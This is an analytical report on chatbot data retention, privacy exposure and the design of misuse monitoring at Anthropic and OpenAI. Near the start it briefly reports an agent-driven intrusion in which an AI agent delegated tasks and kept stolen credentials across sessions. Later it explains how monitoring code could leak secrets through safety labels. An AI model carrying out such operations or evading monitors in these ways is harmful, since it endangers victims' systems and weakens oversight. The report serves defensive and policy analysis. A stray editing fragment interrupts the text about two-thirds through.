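Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 provides better evidence that misuse can span sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes one case from it, an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. But all the cases in the report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover. Anthropic (2026) found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, and pointed to their stronger safeguards. The cases ended in August, when Fable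 had been available for less than three months. The absence of cases could reflect good safeguards, the short period or undetected misuse, and can't show whether retention helped.

Under the rule as Anthropic described it in June, its automated systems have 30 days to flag a conversation, and it can keep flagged conversations for much longer. A 30-day limit could work well if the monitoring usually raises an alert within a week, even if staff then investigate for months. It would help much less with a failure that the monitoring doesn't recognise and someone else reports later. Incidents that went unnoticed for longer seem to favour a longer limit, although they differ from the cases the rule addresses. US Rep. Casar's office stressed in a letter to Anthropic that the company had missed its April break-in for roughly three months, and the contractors' classifier gap lasted eleven months.

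The number may also have come from existing practice. Anthropic and OpenAI both used limits of about 30 days for API data, and Anthropic may have extended that limit to customers who had been exempt. Its published arguments are consistent with this explanation.

Anthropic could test the limit with data it already has. For each case of misuse it caught that spanned several requests, it could publish the time between the first and last relevant requests. It could also rerun its monitoring on one day, seven days and 30 days of traffic and count the cases found in each, which would show how many a shorter period would miss. This wouldn't show how many more cases 90 days would catch, because Anthropic would have deleted the older records unless they had been flagged.

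### Current periods at Anthropic and OpenAI

The 30-day figure applies to only some of the records the two companies keep. The table lists the retention periods in their policies on the dates shown, from shortest to longest.

| Record | Provider and date | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
| Responses generated in the background for later collection | OpenAI API, November 2026 | About 10 minutes |
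| Cached data that saves reprocessing a prompt | OpenAI API, November 2026 | Up to 24 hours |
| API prompts and answers | Anthropic, June 2026 | Up to 30 days |
| Logs for detecting abuse | OpenAI API, November 2026 | Up to 30 days by default |
| Chats that a consumer has deleted | Anthropic, July 2026 | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Prompts and answers from Covered Models | Anthropic, November 2026 | At least 30 days |
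| Flagged conversations, consumer or business | Anthropic, June and July 2026 | Up to 2 years |
| Feedback and the data submitted with it | Anthropic, June and July 2026 | 5 years |
| De-identified chats that consumers allow for training | Anthropic, July 2026 | Up to 5 years |
| Transcripts of local Claude Code sessions, for an employer's compliance staff | Anthropic, November 2026 | 6 years by default |
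| Classifier scores for flagged conversations | Anthropic, June and July 2026 | Up to 7 years |
| Conversations that a developer saves on the server | OpenAI API, November 2026 | Until deleted |

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the consumer periods. A consumer's chat normally stays in the account until the person deletes it, so the 30 days start only then. Claude Enterprise customers can set their own period, with a minimum of 30 days.

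Anthropic has given two accounts of how long it keeps API data that are hard to reconcile. In June, *How long do you store my organization's data?* described deletion within 30 days as standard. By late November, Anthropic's developer documentation said that the company did not retain conversation content by default, except for Covered Models. The policy may have changed in between, or the June page may have described an upper limit. Customers who need a definite answer would have to check their contracts.

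Even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years. OpenAI can withdraw ZDR for a model from a particular customer to investigate or prevent severe risks, which it calls Safety Retention. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. A court can also order a company to keep records that it would otherwise delete.

Because flagged conversations are kept so much longer, false alarms account for much of what a provider holds about its users. The detector assumed for the chat service flags 10,009 conversations a day. If the provider kept them all for two years, it would hold 7.3 million, of which about 6,600 would contain a dangerous answer. The rest would be false alarms, including conversations with the novelists and nurses whose questions the detector misjudged.

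Keeping scores for seven years and text for two is a form of tiering. A provider could use a five-year-old score to see that someone had broken its rules before, but it could not check whether the classifier had been right, because the text would have been deleted.

### Legal floors and ceilings

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for logs from high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. A general chat service or the shop's refund agent would usually not count as high-risk, however capable its model.

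Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for logs controlled by a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work.

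These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. No provider was therefore under the six-month duty in late 2026.

#### Whether the log must contain the text

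Article 12 refers to events and doesn't generally require a copy of the system's inputs or outputs. But for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the result, and the input data that led to a match. The logs don't have to include inputs that matched nobody.

For other high-risk systems, the answer depends on what investigators need to learn from the log. If a company uses a model to rank job applications, its log could record the time, the model version, the applicant's reference number, the score and whether a recruiter overruled it. That would probably be enough to show that scores had shifted after an update. An investigator would also need the applications to find out whether the model had marked down applicants who mentioned a disability. The company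 could keep those in its recruitment system and put only a reference in the log, provided it didn't delete them before an investigator needed them.

If a provider's logging software automatically writes full prompts into the log, the provider may have to keep the prompts for six months as well. A careful provider would therefore store prompts separately from the log from the start, so that it could delete the text after 30 days and keep a metadata-only record of each event for the full six months. At ten million events a day and 250 bytes each, the six-month log would be less than half a terabyte.

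#### GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits how long organisations may keep personal data but doesn't set a fixed number of days. Under its minimisation principle, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Under its storage limitation principle, it may keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. The organisation must also be able to show that it follows both principles.

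GDPR allows an organisation to keep personal data for 30 days if it can show that it needs to. Willing reports that regulated businesses couldn't adopt Anthropic's models because storing the data would violate GDPR, among other rules, which is too strong as a general statement. Security can be a legitimate reason to keep data, but the organisation has to justify the period it chose. The argument that some attacks span several sessions doesn't explain why it needs 30 days instead of 10.

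The AI Act's six-month minimum conflicts with GDPR less than it might seem to. Articles 19 and 26 of the Act both allow for exceptions in other EU or national law, particularly data protection law. An operator can also meet the minimum with records that contain little personal data. The Act's logging requirement would be a much weaker justification for keeping every applicant's full conversation for six months.

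#### ISO/IEC 24970

The AI Act doesn't list the fields that most high-risk systems must log, so providers need a more detailed standard to design their logs. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing one, ISO/IEC 24970, which was in draft in 2025. Following the finished standard wouldn't automatically show compliance with the Act, because under Article 40 a provider is presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised European standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal.

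## What stored conversations expose

If the chat service kept conversations for 30 days, it would hold about 300 dangerous answers among 300 million conversations. How much privacy everyone else would lose depends on what they wrote and who, besides the operator, might read it.

### What people tell chatbots

Two recent studies measured how often people reveal personal information to ChatGPT. Both teams paid users to download and donate their complete histories.

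*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 135,000 conversations from 300 people in the US and four European countries. Users revealed personal data in 35% of the conversations and 22% of the turns (a turn is one message and its reply). They most often mentioned places, family and friends, and health.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They sorted the flagged messages by subject:

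| Subject | Share of flagged messages |
|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% |
| Mental state, personality and mood | 11.6% |
| Location and mobility | 11.0% |
| Wealth and salary | 5.9% |
| Family life and relationships | 4.0% |
| Physical health | 3.9% |
| Personal identifiers | 2.0% |
| Account credentials | 1.9% |
| Eleven other subjects | 16.0% |

People revealed far more by describing their lives than by typing identifiers. Credentials were a small share of what they revealed, but they appeared in about 8,000 messages and could help a thief get into other accounts.

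The two rates aren't comparable, because the teams used different definitions and counted different units. Both teams also relied on language models to label the text. In a check by Karnam and colleagues, the model's personal-data labels matched human judgements on 79% of a sample of 262 turns. That 21% error rate is about as large as the 22% of turns the model labelled as containing personal data, so the true share could be quite different. The team also recruited only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, who may confide more than occasional users do, but people with the most to hide probably didn't volunteer.

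If the 35% applied to the chat service, its users would reveal personal data in 3.5 million conversations a day. The operator would store about 350,000 of these conversations for each dangerous answer it stored.

### Why removing names is often not enough

A user who never gives her name might mention over several months that she teaches chemistry in a small town, has twins and is recovering from knee surgery. Each of these facts fits thousands of people, but perhaps only one person fits them all. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite a well-known estimate that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population.

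Until recently, identifying people from anonymised text required a human investigator. Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do it instead. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts, and the researchers removed names, usernames and links from the summaries. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly and gave no answer for 86. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

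These people had published their own identities, so they had little reason to be careful in their posts. Lermen and colleagues accept that the 67% figure is probably too high for people trying to stay anonymous.

Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted for privacy and published. In them, an AI interviewed 125 scientists about how they use AI in their research. The agent was run on the 33 scientists who had discussed past projects, and it produced names for 11. The researchers judged nine of these correct and two wrong, but could not confirm this. Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish papers about the projects they describe. A person asking about a rash has no such public record to match, unless she also mentions her work.

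At these prices, an attacker with a million stolen histories would pay $1–4 million to run the agent on all of them. It would be much cheaper to search the text first for a particular employer or illness and run the agent only on the matches.

An attacker can also learn about a person without finding their name. Zaman and Garimella deleted every message in which a user stated an age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then had a language model guess the characteristics of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. Based on their figures, the model guessed gender correctly for roughly 76% of people and country for 81%. Always guessing "male" would have been right for 66%, and always guessing "India" for 43%.

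The country result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Brazilians were identifiable mostly by their use of Portuguese. Some place names may also have remained in the text. Zaman and Garimella describe removing them in their introduction, but their methods section describes using the name detector only to measure disclosure.

The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to treat technical skill as a sign that someone was male and Western, so it misidentified about half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as American or British. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. A company that used such guesses to choose what people see would expose some users and misjudge others.

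### How stored text reaches other people

#### Breaches and vendors

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet, with no password. It contained over a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. Engineers kept these logs to run the service, but storing them in an open database put users at risk. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

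In November 2025, an attacker copied a dataset from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used to study developers' activity on the website for its API. The dataset included developers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser types. OpenAI said that the attacker got no prompts, answers, passwords or keys. It stopped using Mixpanel, but didn't say how many people the breach affected.

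The DeepSeek breach exposed content and the Mixpanel breach exposed metadata. Metadata can identify people but reveals little about what they wrote, unless it includes classifier labels. Even without labels, it can help a criminal send a real customer a convincing fake email from "OpenAI". Redacted content can describe someone's illness in detail without a name attached. The two are most dangerous together. If an attacker has a redacted chat that began at 02:14:07 and a metadata-only record that links that second to an email address, the redaction no longer protects the user.

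#### Staff and contractors

Companies also deliberately let people read conversations to rate answers or check alerts. In August 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors who rated conversations with Meta's AI had seen users' names, phone numbers and photographs. They saw this information while doing the job Meta had given them. The number of users whose chats they read isn't public, which is common with this kind of exposure because the company has no breach to announce.

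#### Courts

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles without permission. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, in case it contained evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team users of ChatGPT and most API customers, including chats that users had deleted. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also had no effect on customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never stored their text.

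OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. If an American and a French user each deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI may therefore still have the American's. OpenAI must also still preserve the output of accounts linked to websites that the publishers listed, wherever those accounts are.

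A separate order required OpenAI to hand over conversations. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that the publishers first asked for 120 million chats and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample by keyword and produce only the chats involving the publishers' work. The magistrate judge refused, reasoning that the other chats could also help show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with newspapers, which matters for OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

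District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He called users' privacy interests "sincere" but considered them adequately protected, because the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of stored logs, OpenAI would remove identifying information, and a court order already restricted how the parties could use evidence. He rejected OpenAI's comparison of the chats to wiretapped phone calls because users had chosen to send their messages to OpenAI.

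OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* confirms that the company complied. It describes access controls meant to stop the publishers from copying or printing chats that aren't relevant to the case. It also says that Anthropic had agreed to produce five million conversations in other litigation.

The dispute has since turned to whether OpenAI kept too little. *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* says they accuse it of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them. They also allege that OpenAI made the data it handed over unusable for analysis.

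In August, OpenAI denied violating the preservation order and opposed sanctions that could stop it from relying on the 20 million chats (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). On 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, a decision without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

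The episode shows the limits of a deletion schedule. OpenAI had promised to delete chats within 30 days, but a court could suspend that promise for everyone whose text OpenAI still had. The order did not affect customers whose text OpenAI had never stored, because there was nothing to preserve.

One person's chats can also become an issue in court. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes United States v. Heppner, a February 2026 criminal case in which the defendant used a public AI tool to create documents and later shared them with his lawyer. The judge held that legal privilege did not protect the documents, partly because the provider's privacy policy allowed it to collect and use what people typed, which made it harder to claim that the user expected confidentiality.

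#### Reuse for other purposes

An operator that keeps conversations to catch failures may later use them for other purposes, such as training models or choosing advertisements. Zaman and Garimella warn that advertising systems could build profiles directly from what people ask a chatbot. To see how informative such profiles might be, they collected Google and YouTube histories from 212 of their Indian participants. The model guessed age group, education and voting preference best from ChatGPT logs, while searches worked better for gender, religion and income. Overall, stored conversations are therefore roughly as revealing for profiling as the search histories that advertisers have used for two decades.

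People can be identified from released conversations even after a company has tried to protect them. Anthropic released 125 transcripts of interviews with scientists about how they use AI, and outside researchers tested whether they could identify the speakers. Lermen and colleagues identified nine, after another researcher had identified six out of 24. The researchers wanted to warn people about the risk, but anyone else could download the same files.

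### Redaction and its errors

An operator can try to remove personal details before storing a conversation. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that does this and is small enough to run on a laptop. It looks for eight kinds of text: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. On a large synthetic benchmark, OpenAI (2026) measured its recall at 98%, meaning it found 98% of the text it should have.

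Suppose the chat service's users type five million identifiers a day. A filter with 98% recall misses 2% of them, or 100,000 a day. After 30 days, the store contains three million identifiers that the operator believes it has removed.

Even this figure is slightly too favorable to the filter, because the 98% counts tokens instead of whole identifiers. A filter that removes the street from an address but leaves the house number gets credit for most of the address. OpenAI's results by language appear to count whole identifiers, since their combined scores match those OpenAI reports for complete matches. Recall in those results averages about 96%, which would leave nearly 200,000 identifiers a day fully or partly exposed.

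Recall also depends on the text. The table applies several of OpenAI's results to the same five million identifiers, treating each recall figure as if it counted whole identifiers:

| Test | Recall | Missed each day |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark | 98.0% | 100,000 |
| Synthetic medical and legal questions | 79.5% | 1,025,000 |
| The same questions, after training on a tenth of that dataset's training examples | 96.0% | 200,000 |
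| Identifiers alone, with no words to explain them | 58.4% | 2,080,000 |

Some of the misses come from unusual account numbers in the medical and legal questions. The last test is harsher than most real conversations, but people do sometimes reply to a question with only a number. Recall was also lower in some languages, such as Hausa (80%), and for phone numbers and similar details written out in words (67%).

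Training the filter on the operator's own data would probably help, as it did with the medical and legal questions. But someone would first have to label real identifiers in real conversations, which means reading the text the filter is supposed to protect.

The filter also removes things it shouldn't. On the medical and legal questions, only 41% of what it flagged counted as personal information, partly because that dataset labels only details about the person asking. OpenAI warns that excess redaction can remove context that reviewers need. For example, an investigator trying to work out why a model recommended a dangerous dose might find that the filter had wrongly redacted the prescription number or the date of the last dose as personal information.

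Even with perfect recall, the filter would leave most of what people disclose in place. Jobs, habits and moods made up 55% of the messages that Zaman and Garimella flagged, and none of these is among the filter's eight categories. They are also the kind of clue that Lermen and colleagues' agent used. OpenAI describes the filter as one layer of protection and "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee". In its public account of the 20 million chats, OpenAI gives no error rate for the process it used to de-identify them.

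### Restricting who can read

An operator that has to keep the text can limit who opens it. Under its 30-day rule, Anthropic allows access only to a small set of approved reviewers and records each access in a log they can't alter. Eligible customers can also receive logs that show when someone looked at their data.

These controls should be good at preventing casual snooping. An employee curious about a celebrity's chats can't simply look them up, and a reviewer who did would leave evidence. But the log records only that a reviewer opened a conversation, not whether they then photographed the screen or told a friend about it. If someone steals a reviewer's password, the thief's activity will look like ordinary work in the log until someone notices an odd pattern. An intruder who reaches the database by another route, as anyone could have done at DeepSeek, may not appear in the reviewers'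 log at all.

Access controls also don't protect users from reviewers who follow the rules. The detector assumed for the chat service wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. Someone who has three harmless conversations a day will have 1,095 in a year, and the chance that the detector flags at least one is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1095} \approx 67\%.$$

If reviewers read every alert, two out of three regular users would have a stranger read one of their conversations each year. This assumes that false alarms are spread evenly across users, but a novelist or a nurse would trigger far more of them than someone who only asks for recipes.

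The operator could instead have reviewers read 100 randomly chosen alerts a day. A regular user's yearly chance of exposure would then fall to about 1%, but reviewers would find a dangerous answer only about once every 11 days. A more precise detector is the only change that improves both figures. Anthropic's description of its controls doesn't include the number of conversations reviewers open, which customers would need to make this calculation.

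### Encryption and deletion

Operators usually encrypt stored data, which makes it unreadable without a key and protects users if someone steals a disk. Encryption does much less against an attacker who gets in through the operator's own software, because that software decrypts the data for anyone it accepts as authorised. Disk encryption would not have helped DeepSeek's users, since the database returned data to anyone who queried it.

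Anthropic lets eligible customers manage their own encryption keys. A customer can make the stored text unreadable, even to Anthropic, by withdrawing the key. But while the key is active, Anthropic's systems must be able to decrypt the text to check it for misuse, so the customer still has to trust those systems.

Deleting the text removes the risk only if the operator deletes every copy. Suppose the chat service deletes conversations after 30 days but makes a backup each night and keeps each backup for 60 days. The last backup that includes a given conversation will survive until about day 90, three times as long as the published period. Restoring an old backup after a failure may also bring back deleted conversations, unless the operator kept a list of them and deletes them again.

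Backups are often large files, and an operator can't easily delete a single conversation from them. The operator can instead encrypt each conversation with its own key and destroy the key when the conversation is due for deletion, which makes every copy unreadable at once. The operator has to keep the keys out of the backups, because anyone with a backed-up key could still read the conversation.

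OpenAI says it permanently deletes chats from its systems within 30 days of a user's request, with legal and security exceptions, but it doesn't explain in its account of the preservation order how this applies to backups. Deleting a chat also doesn't remove copies that have already left the operator, such as those in a contractor's notes, a published dataset or evidence in a lawsuit.

### Whether users know, and whether it matters to them

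People who know a company keeps their conversations might leave out a diagnosis or not ask at all. There is little direct evidence about how often this happens.

Surveys suggest that many users don't know what happens to their text. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that people were unsure how secure their chats were and that collections of real chats contained health conditions and passport numbers. Even people who considered themselves careful about privacy often disclosed sensitive details indirectly.

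People may share sensitive information with chatbots partly because they think they will get a worse answer if they hold back. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students tended to reveal it when they thought the chatbot needed it for the task. Some would not anonymise it if that affected accuracy even slightly. The students were more careful about details they saw as obviously dangerous, such as social security numbers, and were sometimes unsure what else counted as sensitive. The study was small, and the students worked on set tasks instead of their own problems.

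text's source title, if any, and there is none.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Neither study measured what people do when a retention period changes. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) comes closer by examining how presenting a chatbot as ephemeral affects people's feelings about confiding in it. Those feelings are still weak evidence of what people would type under a real retention policy.

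The donated histories show no sign that people become more guarded with experience. On average, the first half of a user's history contained 52% of the messages that Zaman and Garimella flagged, so people disclosed almost as much in the second half. Karnam and colleagues found that disclosure became more common over time. Neither result shows whether users knew that the company stored their chats, so they may have been unaware of it or may have decided that the help was worth it.

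The evidence about organisations is clearer. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 after Anthropic began requiring retention, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its secret puzzles on the model. Both have staff whose job includes reading retention policies, so their reactions are weak evidence of how someone who has never read one would react.

In June 2025, OpenAI told users that the New York Times case required it to keep even their deleted chats. The histories that Karnam and colleagues analysed run from January 2023 to October 2025, so the team could check whether the same people disclosed less after the announcement. If disclosure didn't fall, the team would still need to ask those people whether they had heard about the announcement.

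## Detecting failures when the provider cannot read the content

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model through a provider's API. On Monday, someone using the hospital's API key (the code that identifies its account) pastes in a list of its servers and asks which known flaws would let a person log in without a password. The hospital's IT staff might ask this so they can fix the flaws. On Saturday, someone uses the same key to ask how to switch off backups without setting off an alert. Together, the requests look like preparation for ransomware, an attack in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment.

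The hospital doesn't want the provider's staff to see its list of servers, but it wants someone to notice the attack. Companies have tried four ways to meet both needs: zero data retention (ZDR) with a check on each request, Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP), and confidential computing, which processes data inside protected hardware.

| Design | Where Monday's text is on Saturday | Who holds the keys | What reads the text | What the provider's staff receive | Who investigates |
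|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR with a check on each request | Deleted, apart from exceptions | The provider, for any text it keeps | The provider's classifiers, once | A label, plus the text in exceptional cases | The provider, usually without the text |
| EFS | The hospital's cloud account | The hospital | Anthropic's monitoring software | An alert and metadata | The hospital |
| PSP | The hospital's systems, or encrypted storage at OpenAI | The hospital | OpenAI's automated systems | A category and a severity | The hospital |
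| Confidential computing with fixed log fields | Deleted | The protected hardware, while it works | Code that outsiders can identify and inspect | The fixed fields | Nobody has the text |

### A check on each request

Under ZDR, the provider's software still has to decrypt Monday's request, because the model can't answer encrypted text. Classifiers score the request and the answer at about the same time, and the provider then deletes both. The classifiers would probably pass Monday's question, since hospitals have good reasons to ask it. Saturday's might pass too, as a question about maintenance. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says its existing ZDR checks evaluate each interaction individually, so they would not compare the two questions.

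A provider could make some comparisons over time by keeping a classifier's labels instead of the text. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia as saying that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains something. According to *Governance overlay*, a third-party guide to Anthropic's terms, zero data retention doesn't remove the results of Anthropic's safety classifiers. But if Monday's label was only "harmless", it wouldn't help the provider connect Monday's activity to Saturday's, and nobody could go back to the text to correct the label.

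ZDR's exceptions for flagged text and images apply to the hospital too. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so if a classifier wrongly flagged a clinical photograph of a child, an OpenAI reviewer could see a patient's image. Anthropic warns that ZDR also may not cover data that third-party websites process during a web search, so a site could keep a query that named the hospital's software.

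### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Under EFS, the hospital still has Monday's text on Saturday. Anthropic's systems copy each prompt and response to the hospital's cloud storage and promptly delete their temporary copies, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. For the Mythos and Fable models, the hospital must keep the text for 30 days, and the text is encrypted with the hospital's own key.

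Monitoring software then decrypts and reads a rolling window of recent traffic. Metz reports that the cloud service runs this software, which Anthropic wrote, in "occasional 15-minute scans". According to Help Net Security, all the data stays within the cloud company's environment on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud.

If the software connects Monday's request with Saturday's, it creates a Safety Case, a report that lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The report contains no prompts or responses, so the hospital's security team uses the identifiers to open the transcripts in its own storage. The team might find that the key belonged to a technician who was on holiday on Saturday, which Anthropic's reviewers could not have learned from the text. The team can then cancel the key and report back to Anthropic, which received a separate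 alert without the transcripts.

Whether the software connects the two requests depends on the length of the window, which Anthropic had not disclosed when Help Net Security examined the plan in September. With a two-day window, Monday's request would drop out before Saturday's arrived. In a post quoted by The Stack, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that unusual activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour", but this doesn't show whether the window would cover five days. The time between scans matters too, because a thief who starts just after one scan can work unnoticed until the next.

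According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, each time Anthropic uses a customer's key, the operation appears in the audit logs of the customer's cloud provider. These logs would show the hospital that its key was used at 3 a.m. on Sunday, but not what the software did with the decrypted text. Text that Anthropic stored before the hospital turned the feature on stays under Anthropic's own keys, so withdrawing the hospital's key doesn't affect it.

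In Anthropic's September announcement, customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review were each opt-in, so a customer may have some of these protections without the others. It has to check which ones it has turned on before assuming that nobody at Anthropic can read its text.

### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's system works similarly. The hospital can keep the text on infrastructure it controls. In August, OpenAI was also developing an option in which OpenAI would store the text, encrypted with keys the customer controls. In both cases, automated systems analyse related requests together. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* adds that these systems then discard the data and retain only narrowly defined signals about any abuse.

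On Saturday, the hospital would receive the full alert, while OpenAI would receive only a category and a severity, such as "cyberattack, high". OpenAI would use these to decide whether to act against the account. If it suspended the hospital by mistake, the hospital could appeal and send the transcripts as evidence.

OpenAI says its staff have no copy of the customer's keys, but its software still has to decrypt the text to analyse it. OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ*, which covers an existing product for customer-managed keys, describes how this can work. The product uses envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and the customer's key encrypts that first key. When OpenAI's software needs the data, it calls the customer's key service to decrypt the first key. OpenAI therefore needs permission to use the customer's key but never has to hold it. OpenAI hasn't said whether PSP works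 this way.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" is a different promise from "our systems can't see it". Someone who can change the monitoring software might be able to make it copy the decrypted text elsewhere. Customer-managed keys don't prevent this, so the hospital has to trust the company's controls over its own engineers.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

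Confidential computing is meant to reduce the need for that trust. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and keeps its memory encrypted. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on LessWrong, describes the goal as preventing the provider from accessing users' data even if it has full administrative control of the server.

The hospital can't inspect the server, so it needs evidence that its request will go to protected hardware running the right program. Remote attestation supplies this evidence. The details vary, but a typical exchange works as follows:

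1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. A change to one line of the program produces a different fingerprint.
3. The hospital's computer sends the server a random number. The chip signs a statement that contains this number, the fingerprint and a public encryption key whose secret half exists only inside the protected area.
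4. The hospital's computer checks the signature and the random number, which shows that the statement is new. It also checks that the fingerprint belongs to an approved version of the software.
5. It encrypts the request with the key from the statement, so only the protected area can decrypt it.

If an engineer added a line that copied prompts to disk, the fingerprint would change and the hospital's computer would refuse to send anything. But attestation shows only which program is running. Someone still has to read the program to check whether it protects the text, and confirm that the published code produces the same fingerprint. A flaw in the chip could also undermine these protections.

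Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI tasks that are too demanding for its devices. The system deletes each request after answering it and has no general-purpose log where an engineer could record arbitrary text. Only log fields that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave the server.

Suppose a service like this logs the time, the model version, the number of tokens, an error code and a safety label with eight categories and four levels of severity. The label has 32 possible values, so it carries five bits of information, compared with 64,000 bits in an 8 KB chat. No single label could contain the hospital's list of servers. A malicious program could still leak a password a few bits at a time by setting false labels on many requests, so auditors have to check the code that sets the label as well as the list of fields. Even when that code works as intended,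 five bits can't describe a failure that nobody anticipated.

Cryptography can also hide text from the provider by letting the model compute directly on encrypted data, but this is far too slow for a chat service. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on running language models in protected hardware, cites one such system that generates about 0.2 tokens a second, so a 180-token answer would take 15 minutes.

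OpenAI is testing protected hardware in a separate product, Private Inference, which runs the model in "attested confidential environments" (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The same technique could in principle show customers which monitoring program reads their stored text. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work in this area, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Updates are a problem because each new classifier changes the program's fingerprint. If customers have to approve every version, a provider can't respond to a new attack within an hour. If their computers accept any version the provider has signed, customers depend on the provider's judgement again.

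### What the companies have shown

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026, though not yet on Microsoft's Foundry service. PSP's status is less clear. OpenAI planned to start rolling it out and publish a technical white paper in September. In late November, the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported, without giving a source, that the rollout had begun on schedule. The Chinese site ifeng.com reported that OpenAI's product page listed PSP as part of a package for businesses. The white paper does not appear to have come out by late November.

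Private Inference was in an alpha test with a small group of customers. According to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI had not disclosed how it was implemented, which customers were testing it or when it would launch.

When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared in September, neither company had published an independent audit of its monitoring system, and neither seems to have done so since. Abdullahi reports that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS in private testing, but Salesforce and Stripe had also advised Anthropic on the design. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and monitoring. The assessments could include PSP, although OpenAI's summary of the programme doesn't mention it.

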